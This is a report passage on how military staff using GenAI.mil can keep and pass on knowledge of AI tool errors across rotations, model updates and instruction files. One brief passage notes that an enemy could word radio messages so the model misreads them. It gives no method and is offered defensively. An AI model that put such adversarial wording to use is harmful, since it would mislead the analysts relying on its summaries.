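A log can fail because nobody reads it, as happened with many of the official lessons databases. ASRS has many more readers. Its online database gets a little over 2,100 searches a month, while its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, had about 741,800 views in 2023, or nearly 62,000 a month. Searches and views are different measures, but the gap suggests that a few well-chosen stories reach more people than a searchable archive. The section could read out one entry at each Monday meeting.

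It could also display old entries next to the outputs they concern. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) describe a similar idea, "social transparency", in which users of an AI system see what their colleagues did with its earlier recommendations, who those colleagues were, when they did it and why. They developed these four elements in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems.

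Each participant played a salesperson with an AI tool that recommended a price of $100 for some software and listed the factors behind it. The participant named a price, then saw how colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. Most had rejected the tool's price. One of them, a director, had sold at a loss because of the pandemic.

After seeing these records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices varied, fell from $57.20 to $15.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. But the scenario was fictional and had no correct price, and the study had no comparison group. It therefore shows that colleagues' records can change people's decisions, but not that the records improve them.

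A group can become more confident and more alike in its opinions and still be wrong. The sailors on the McCain, for example, shared a false belief about the emergency button. Some of Ehsan and colleagues' participants said they would trust an AI more if colleagues they trusted had accepted its advice. A salesperson at least finds out whether the client bought, but in an intelligence section, "seven colleagues accepted this kind of summary" may mean only that seven people didn't check. The display should therefore show which outputs somebody compared with the original and which ones people only used.

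Participants ranked what happened as the most useful element, closely followed by why, while who and when ranked far lower. A staff that uses a language model should probably give the date more weight than the participants did, because an entry from before the model's last update may no longer apply.

A security architect said in an interview that institutional memory was "never written anywhere" and that having such records in one place would greatly change how newcomers are trained. On blame, another participant said that knowing a colleague had made a similar choice "distributes the risk" of overruling the AI, but warned that an organisation inclined to watch its staff could use the records for surveillance.

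Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that this approach suits large language models because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works internally. Most users can't inspect a commercial model and wouldn't understand what they saw if they could, but they can still attach a note to one of its outputs.

### Entries that outlive the model

A log can also do harm if people keep following it after the model has changed. Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of a model change in their assembly-line game, where players judged 150 objects. Halfway through, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. The new version introduced no new kinds of error for some players, but for others it made errors on objects where the AI had previously been safe to trust. The second group did worse than players whose AI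 never improved, because they had to relearn when the AI was wrong.

The game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. A player who knows the old boundary earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that the update moves every error to objects she trusts. She still works out the old 20% herself, which earns nothing, and accepts the AI's advice on the rest. Of every 100 objects, she accepts right advice on 65 and wrong advice on 15, so her average is

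(65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents

Once she learns the new boundary, she can earn 3.4 cents, a little more than before. In the game she gets feedback after every object, but a staff that rarely finds out whether its tool was right could stay in the bad period for months.

The same thing could happen in the invented section. Before an update, the model gets ten summaries wrong each day, and the staff catch eight. The new version gets six wrong, so its accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. If none of the six fits the twelve known patterns, the staff could miss all of them, three times the two they missed before. This is the worst case, since a real update would probably leave some patterns in place.

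Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what users could rely on:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers calculated the score for small statistical models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. For each task, they trained one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. These models were far simpler than a language model, so the numbers don't apply to language models.

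A developer can train a model to be more compatible. Training normally reduces a penalty L for wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, D, which applies only to examples that the old version got right:

L + λD

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding new errors. They found that developers could often raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but that high compatibility could reduce performance more. A staff can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can rerun its own saved cases after each update.

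Rerunning saved failures after an update shows which warnings still apply, provided that somebody ran each one several times before the update. The error in the sergeant's entry returned in four runs out of five. If the new version handles the same report correctly five times in a row, something has probably changed, because at an 80% error rate, five clean runs would happen only 0.03% of the time. If the error had returned in just one run out of five, five clean runs would be weak evidence of a change, since the old version would produce them about a third of the time.

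The section also has to save correct outputs, because the compatibility score depends on cases that the old version got right, which an error log doesn't include. Testing these cases takes more work than rerunning the failures. If 2% of previously correct summaries are now wrong, the section gets about four new errors a day. An analyst would have to compare about 150 new summaries with their originals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At three minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours, or about a working day after each update.

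When an error stops recurring, the staff should mark the entry as closed under the new version and keep it, because a later update could bring the error back. Software could flag every open entry that nobody has tested on the current version. If the portal doesn't show when the vendor changes the model, rerunning five saved cases every Monday would give some warning.

### Instructions written for the tool

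A staff can also write what it knows into instructions for the tool, as software teams already do on a large scale. Coding agents, which are AI programs that edit software with little human help, start each session with no memory of the project. Programmers write instruction files, with names such as AGENTS.md, for the agent to read at the start. A file may list the main folders, explain how to run tests, and forbid certain changes.

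In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from older, popular projects without them. The agents worked with no file, an AI-generated file or, on the first set of tasks, the developers' file. The developers' files improved success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. AI-generated files slightly reduced it, again not significantly, and raised costs by 20 to 23%.

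The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing software packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. General overviews of a project didn't help them find the right files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only specific requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere. By that advice, "copy the date from the original" would be more useful in the invented section than three paragraphs about what the office does.

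Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared different ways of giving two agents this information, such as loading the whole file or letting them look up relevant pages. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, summarise the result as little or no gain in success, at a higher cost. But they describe another study in which the files made agents faster, and one in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code".

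A staff needs to know whether a written rule stops a known error from happening again, and success on coding tasks only partly answers that. The closest evidence is a study of 160 rule changes, also described by Ghimire and Damian, in which code followed the rules more often after the change. Developers in that study said they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, so they were using the files partly as an error log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a file kept explicitly for this purpose, a "failure-mode ledger", but this is one practitioner's anecdote. An error may also recur despite a written rule, because agents follow their instructions less well as a session goes on.

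Instruction files go out of date like other documents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers actively maintain them. But other research that Ghimire and Damian cite found that developers write many of them once and rarely touch them again, and that the files keep growing because people seldom delete old instructions. In one survey of popular projects, 74% of the instructions had no reason attached, so a successor can't tell whether they still matter.

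Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 instruction files against the software they described. Of 41,090 statements about the locations of files and folders, only an estimated 2.2% were wrong. When a change to the software made such a statement wrong, developers corrected the statement 61% of the time, usually in the same change. Rules about which parts of the software may use which others were much less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 (18%) were already untrue when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed untrue. Those 33 rules described the design the team wanted, but nobody had marked them as goals.

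Programmers who move a folder can also edit the file that says where it is, so they can correct the statement in the same change. But the vendor that updates a language model doesn't know about the section's log, so nothing prompts anyone to correct it. A line such as "staff compare every old report with its original" may also describe what a commander ordered rather than what people do.

### Agents whose builders have left

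Staff on GenAI.mil can put their knowledge into the agents they build, and they have already built more than 100,000. MeriTalk reported in July 2026 that wider access to the platform's programming interface would soon let users with some scripting experience build more advanced agents. If each agent has one builder and builders stay in a post for 36 months, about 33,000 of the existing agents will lose their builder within a year. The real number could be much lower, because many users are civilians, who may move less often, and some agents were probably experiments that nobody uses.

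An agent keeps working after its builder leaves, which is useful but risky. Suppose an analyst in the invented section builds an agent that copies the date from every report into its summary. Newcomers get correct dates without knowing that the model used to drop them. Two years later the partner army starts writing the month before the day, and the agent turns 4 May into 5 April. Nobody still in the office knows that the agent handles dates separately, so they blame the model or the partner army.

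The builder could prevent much of this by leaving a short note on the errors the agent corrects and ten saved reports that the agent should summarise correctly. Her colleagues could then test the agent after each model update or change in the partner army's format. They could also run the reports without her date instruction, and remove it if the model now gets every date right on its own.

### A list of weaknesses

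An error log would be useful to an enemy. An enemy who learned that the model merges units with similar names could choose a radio name that resembles another unit's. The entries also quote intelligence reports and together show which tasks a headquarters has handed to a machine.

The section should therefore protect the log as carefully as the reports it quotes and keep it on the same network. CAVNET's posts about patrols and hidden bombs were at least as sensitive as a list of bad summaries, but officers could share them on a secret network.

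An enemy can discover some of the weaknesses anyway. The models on GenAI.mil come from companies that sell similar ones to the public, so anyone can test whether those drop dates from old reports. Hiding these general errors from the unit's own staff would do a lot of harm for little protection. Errors that depend on local material, such as the partner army's report format, are harder for an outsider to find and deserve tighter control. Errors that an enemy could cause on purpose, for example by wording a radio message so that the model misreads it, also deserve tighter control.

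The section could keep two versions of each entry. The full version, with the original report, would stay with people cleared to read that report. A one-sentence version without names or places could go to every office that uses the same model. Restricting access means fewer people can add a case or correct a mistake. The incoming unit should have access before it arrives, as the 3rd Infantry Division did with CAVNET, or newcomers won't be able to read the log during the weeks when they need it most.

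## Would longer tours or permanent staff solve the problem?

A unit could also preserve knowledge of its AI tools' errors by keeping its people longer. Since 2025 the US military has been trying to move its members less often, mainly to save money and make life easier for their families. Longer stays would slow the loss of knowledge about errors that come from local material, though probably by less than the announced cuts in moves suggest. They would help little with errors that change whenever the vendor updates the model.

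### What the cuts in moves would change

On 22 May 2025, in a memo titled *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes*, the Pentagon ordered the services to plan cuts to their budgets for "discretionary" moves, starting at 10% in fiscal 2027 and rising to 50% in fiscal 2030 (Department of Defense, 2025). Discretionary moves include many of those between bases in the United States, to and from overseas posts, and for training. According to a fact sheet with the same title, 260,000 to 280,000 people move each year, at a cost of about $5 billion (Department of Defense, 2025). GAO's figure for 2024 was over 400,000, so the two probably count different things.

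The Army announced in June 2026 that it was cutting more than 12,000 moves in fiscal 2026 and over 13,600 in fiscal 2027. It is doing this by giving some tank crews bonuses for staying where they are, letting parents stay until a child finishes high school, and having more officers take courses online or on temporary trips (Chipman, 2026, *Army reduces PCS moves to boost readiness and family stability*).

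Cutting 12,000 moves would reduce turnover in units by about 6%, judging by figures from fiscal 2001. The Army made nearly 280,000 moves that year, of which about 86,000 were for new soldiers going to their first post and 85,000 were for people leaving the service. The other 109,000 or so were between posts. Units therefore lost roughly 194,000 people to other posts or to departures from the service. With a 6% reduction, a unit that loses 33 of every 100 people each year would lose 31. Soldiers would also still change jobs within a base, and those changes aren't counted as moves.

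The research organisation RAND has modelled larger changes for the Air Force. In *Air Force Assignment Durations*, Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues (2026) built a spreadsheet model in which people finishing fixed-length posts, such as overseas tours, must be replaced by people from posts with no fixed length, mostly in the United States. Longer overseas tours therefore also mean longer stays in posts at home. The table shows two of the policies they tested.

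| Policy | Effect on stays | Effect on yearly cost of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Extend nearly all overseas tours to 48 months, except 12-month ones | Average officer stay rises from 2.74 to 2.98 years; average enlisted stay from 3.40 to 3.81 | Falls by 13% |
| Raise the average stay in posts without a fixed length to five years | Officers in these posts stay five years instead of a little over three; enlisted people five instead of about four | Falls by 23% for officers and 15% for enlisted people |

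The first policy would save $186 million a year but keep the average officer in place for only three more months. The second would reduce the share of officers who leave each year from about 30% to 20% in a staff section whose posts have no fixed length. But it would also require overseas tours to be about 40% longer, and the researchers haven't tested whether the Air Force has enough optional moves to cut.

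The researchers modelled cost and retention, but for readiness they relied on earlier research about teamwork and learning on the job. One of the experts they consulted said that people spend six months learning a new post, 18 to 24 months doing the job and six months preparing to leave. If so, extending a three-year tour by one year would increase the useful time from two years to three. Nobody measured this, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the extra year people would spend learning where their tools fail.

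The effect on retention is mixed. Each extra year in a post was associated with a drop of 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points in an officer's chance of leaving the service afterwards, and a drop of about 10 points for enlisted people. But people who had moved more often over their careers were also more likely to stay. Atkinson and colleagues point out that this is partly because people who serve longer have time for more moves.

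Exit surveys suggest that long tours suit some ranks better than others. Among majors and lieutenant colonels who left, 49% said that too many moves had influenced their decision, compared with 12% of the most junior airmen. Of those airmen, 62% cited a job with no prospects. Only 27% of leavers answered the survey, and people who stayed may feel differently. Still, if the Air Force kept a bored young analyst in the same job for five years, she might leave the service, and no other unit would benefit from what she knew.

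### Careers that still reward moving

Longer official tours won't keep people in place if they need to move to get promoted. *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways* (2026), a companion report by some of the same RAND researchers, found that Air Force members still expect to have to move often to get promoted. It recommends new guidance for promotion boards.

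The Air Force has tried longer tours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Four-Year Assignments?*, its personnel chief, Lieutenant General Roger Brady, expected four-year tours to deepen officers' knowledge as well as save money. The service raised its minimum tour to four years in 2009, but officers' median stay then got shorter.

A former brigade chemical officer makes a similar criticism of the Army's cuts in *Army PCS Cuts Don't Consider Consequence* (Strategy Without Noise, 2026). Captains in his branch needed to command a company-sized unit to compete for later promotions, and when he considered a post at Aberdeen Proving Ground, it had only two such commands for all the captains there. An officer who can't move to another base may not get a command. He overstates the case by treating every cancelled move as a career move, since the Pentagon's definition also covers routine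 transfers. But he is right that the Army started cutting moves before publishing any new career rules.

Such rules affect reliance knowledge because the officers with the best prospects have the most to lose by staying. If the sergeant in the invented section had to give up a promotion to stay two more years, she would be sensible to leave. The Pentagon's memo does ask the services to let some people specialise and to find ways to promote people with rare skills without moving them.

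### Keeping whole units together

The Army has also tried moving people as groups, an approach called unit manning. Towell (2004) reviews these attempts in *Forging the Sword*. Between 1955 and 1975, the Army tried five plans for sending stable units overseas and generally dropped them because they were too hard to administer or too expensive. In the 1980s, a programme called COHORT formed recruits into companies of 100 to 180 soldiers who then served together for three years. In 2004, the Army was planning to do the same with whole brigades.

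Supporters expected soldiers who knew each other to fight better, but Towell calls the benefits "unproven". Army researchers reported that COHORT and non-COHORT battalions both adapted well in the 1989 US invasion of Panama. The Army's studies of COHORT found that stability produced good units only when leaders and training made use of it. A panel overseeing the programme had advised the Army's scientists not to bother testing whether cohesive units held up better in battle. Towell leaves open the possibility that stability is useful, noting that a stable unit can move on to harder training instead of repeating the basics for newcomers, and that recruits and sergeants had improved a great deal since the 1980s.

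For an AI tool, the lesson about training probably matters most. A staff that stays together for three years but never opens the original reports will learn little about the model.

The Army's combat training centres could be a good place for units to learn about their AI tools' errors. Observers there give a unit detailed feedback after mock battles, and they could tell an intelligence section whether the enemy company in its summary had crossed the river. But Towell describes how units put off transfers before these exercises and then lose many key people as soon as the exercises end. A section could therefore learn more about its model in two weeks than it had all year, and then lose many of the people who learned it.

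Keeping one unit stable can also increase turnover in others. When the Army prepared to send two tank battalions to the Balkans, rules such as those on upcoming transfers and recent deployments barred 211 of their 528 crew members from going. The Army replaced them with crew members from other units, which broke up established crews there too.

Unit manning also has a drawback for unwritten knowledge. In the plan that Towell examined, each brigade would spend six months organising, serve for two and a half years and then disband or rebuild. A staff on that cycle would lose very little of this knowledge until the end of the third year, when it would lose nearly all of it at once.

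### Civilians, contractors and specialists

A civilian employee can spend ten years in an office while three or four officers rotate through the job beside hers. She can learn rare failure patterns that nobody on a three-year tour would see often enough to recognise, and she knows why the office introduced each check. But she may stay behind when the headquarters deploys, so she may never read the reports that cause the most trouble abroad. Colleagues may also rely on her so completely that they learn nothing themselves, which makes her departure more damaging.

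Civilians don't always stay, either. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, reports that a programme offering employees deferred resignation left the Pentagon short of staff. Jacob Glassman, a senior defence official, said the department used 100,000 AI agents to handle the extra work that followed the programme and the war with Iran. One short-handed team told him it had used GenAI.mil to write its best report to Congress in five years. The report may have been that good, but the people most likely to spot a mistake in it could have been among those who had resigned.

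Contractors also use GenAI.mil, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). A contractor who does the same staff work as a civilian employee can learn the same things. Unlike them, a contractor who maintains a tool for several headquarters can learn which errors occur everywhere and which come from one unit's material. She may also hear about an update before the tool's users do. But she may not be allowed to read the secret reports that the tool handles badly, and her employer has a commercial reason to talk more about fixes than about faults.

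When the contract ends, a whole team can leave on the same day. Sometimes the company that wins the next contract hires the old team, and little changes. If it doesn't, the unit loses those people and may also lose the contractor's test cases and notes, unless the contract says they belong to the government. A unit can guard against this by writing into the original contract that the company must deliver all saved failures in a format others can open and work a paid overlap with the next team. Both are much harder to get from a company that has just lost the work.

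Uniformed specialists could combine long experience with access to operations. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, proposes placing AI engineers in ordinary units, where they would build tools and look for ways people misuse them. He would also put a general in charge of the Air Force's AI work for six to ten years. He points out that someone who needs a year to learn a job and loses influence six months before leaving has six useful months in a two-year command and two and a half useful years in a four-year one.

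Sweeney's evidence for long tenure is a series of successful leaders, such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme for 33 years. A list of successes can't show how many officers stayed in a post for ten years and achieved little or defended a bad idea. A general also wouldn't know that a model merges two enemy units into one. The engineers might, but Sweeney's example of an engineer at work is hypothetical.

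*Adjusting Missileer Career Trajectory*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force restructured the careers of its nuclear missile officers to keep more experience at the bases, where the instructors, evaluators and flight commanders had all been in their first four years of service. But missiles stay in service for decades, so what an officer learns about them remains useful far longer than what she learns about a language model.

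### What a champion can carry between units

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force visits units to build tools with them and trains champions to spread the results, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, May 2026). MeriTalk reports that the task force's team worked with soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell and built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team then enlisted the cyber officers involved to help spread the agent.

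Someone who sees the same agent in four headquarters can compare its errors across them, which nobody in a single office can do. If it drops dates in all four, the model is probably at fault, but if only one has the problem, the cause may be that unit's report format. However, a champion who visits for a week sees only the errors that happen that week and, as an enthusiast for the tool, may be slower than others to notice them.

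The task force has reported time saved, which doesn't show how often the faster process is wrong. No published account describes the champions collecting failures. They could easily start, for example by asking each unit for its three worst outputs and showing these to the next unit along with the agent. The task force, rather than its two leaders, would also have to keep the examples, since both leaders are captains who will presumably move on too.

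### What movers and newcomers bring

Rotation also spreads knowledge, because people who move can tell their new colleagues about errors such as dropped dates. RAND's researchers list this sharing of skills across the force as a benefit of the current system.

Longer tours would slow it down. Suppose that one person in ten across the force knows a particular failure pattern. With 36-month tours, a section of ten receives ten newcomers in three years, and the chance that at least one of them knows the pattern is

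1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With 60-month tours it receives six, and the chance falls to 47%. Knowledge of a pattern common to every unit would therefore spread more slowly, but each unit would also forget the pattern more slowly.

The newcomer still has to speak up, and her colleagues have to listen. In a 2005 experiment, Aimee Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine had small groups fold paper boats and then moved a member from one group to another. Groups were more likely to adopt a newcomer's better method if they felt she belonged to the same larger group as they did. Otherwise they often ignored it. Folding paper is far simpler than staff work, but the result suggests that a headquarters may be slow to take good advice from a contractor or an officer of another service.

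Newcomers can also correct an office's mistaken beliefs. James March showed how this might work in a computer model of organisational learning published in 1991. In his model, members learn from the organisation's shared beliefs, and the organisation learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If everyone stays, they soon all believe the same things and have nothing left to learn from each other. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they know different things. Moderate turnover therefore improved the organisation's knowledge in some conditions. When the outside world kept changing, an organisation with no turnover became steadily more out of date.

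A stable team can share a wrong belief about a machine, as the destroyer captains did when they recommended backup steering mode to each other. A newcomer who hasn't heard the office's view of its model may check the model's answers herself, because she doesn't yet trust the office or the model.

But March's organisation could recognise which members were right. A real office can do that only if somebody compares the tool's outputs with the originals. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a newcomer is right, and she will probably give up her opinion to fit in.

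### How often the tool changes

The value of a long stay depends on how long the knowledge itself remains true. Suppose that a newcomer needs L months to learn a failure pattern without help, that people stay for T months on average, and that an update replaces the pattern with a new one every U months on average. If departures and updates happen at random, the person in the post knows the current pattern whenever neither has happened during the last L months. The chance of that is

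e^(−L(1/T + 1/U))

The table uses an invented L of nine months.

| How long the pattern lasts | Known with 36-month stays | Known with 60-month stays |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 78% | 86% |
| 24 months on average | 54% | 59% |
| 6 months on average | 17% | 19% |

Two extra years in the post help noticeably when the pattern never changes, but hardly at all when it changes twice a year. If people could learn the pattern in four and a half months, for example by pooling the errors they find in a log, the figures for 36-month stays would rise to 88%, 73% and 42%, all higher than those for the longer stays.

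The tools have changed quickly. An analyst who began a three-year tour when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 would have started with Gemini. By the following September she would also have had an agent builder, a policy search tool moved from another platform, and new models from two other companies, the last of which the Air Force Personnel Center announced on 1 September. Meanwhile, according to Collins, the Air Force was phasing out NIPRGPT, a chatbot from its research laboratory. Someone who had spent two years learning NIPRGPT's errors could have stayed in the same job and still found that much of what she knew no longer applied.

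Long stays therefore make most sense for work where the errors come from the material. The partner army's habit of mixing sightings with forecasts may cause errors in several successive versions of the model, and a civilian or specialist who reads those reports for six years could learn that habit thoroughly. People who move between units are useful for errors that every user of the model encounters, such as dropped dates, because they can tell their new units about them. If the vendor updates the model often, newcomers and veterans both have to test each new version, and newcomers may do it more willingly because they have no old rules to defend.

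A section could have both experienced staff and newcomers by keeping one person on the partner army's reports for longer than a normal tour while the others rotate. Each new arrival could then spend a morning trying to prove one of that person's rules wrong, using reports that person didn't choose.
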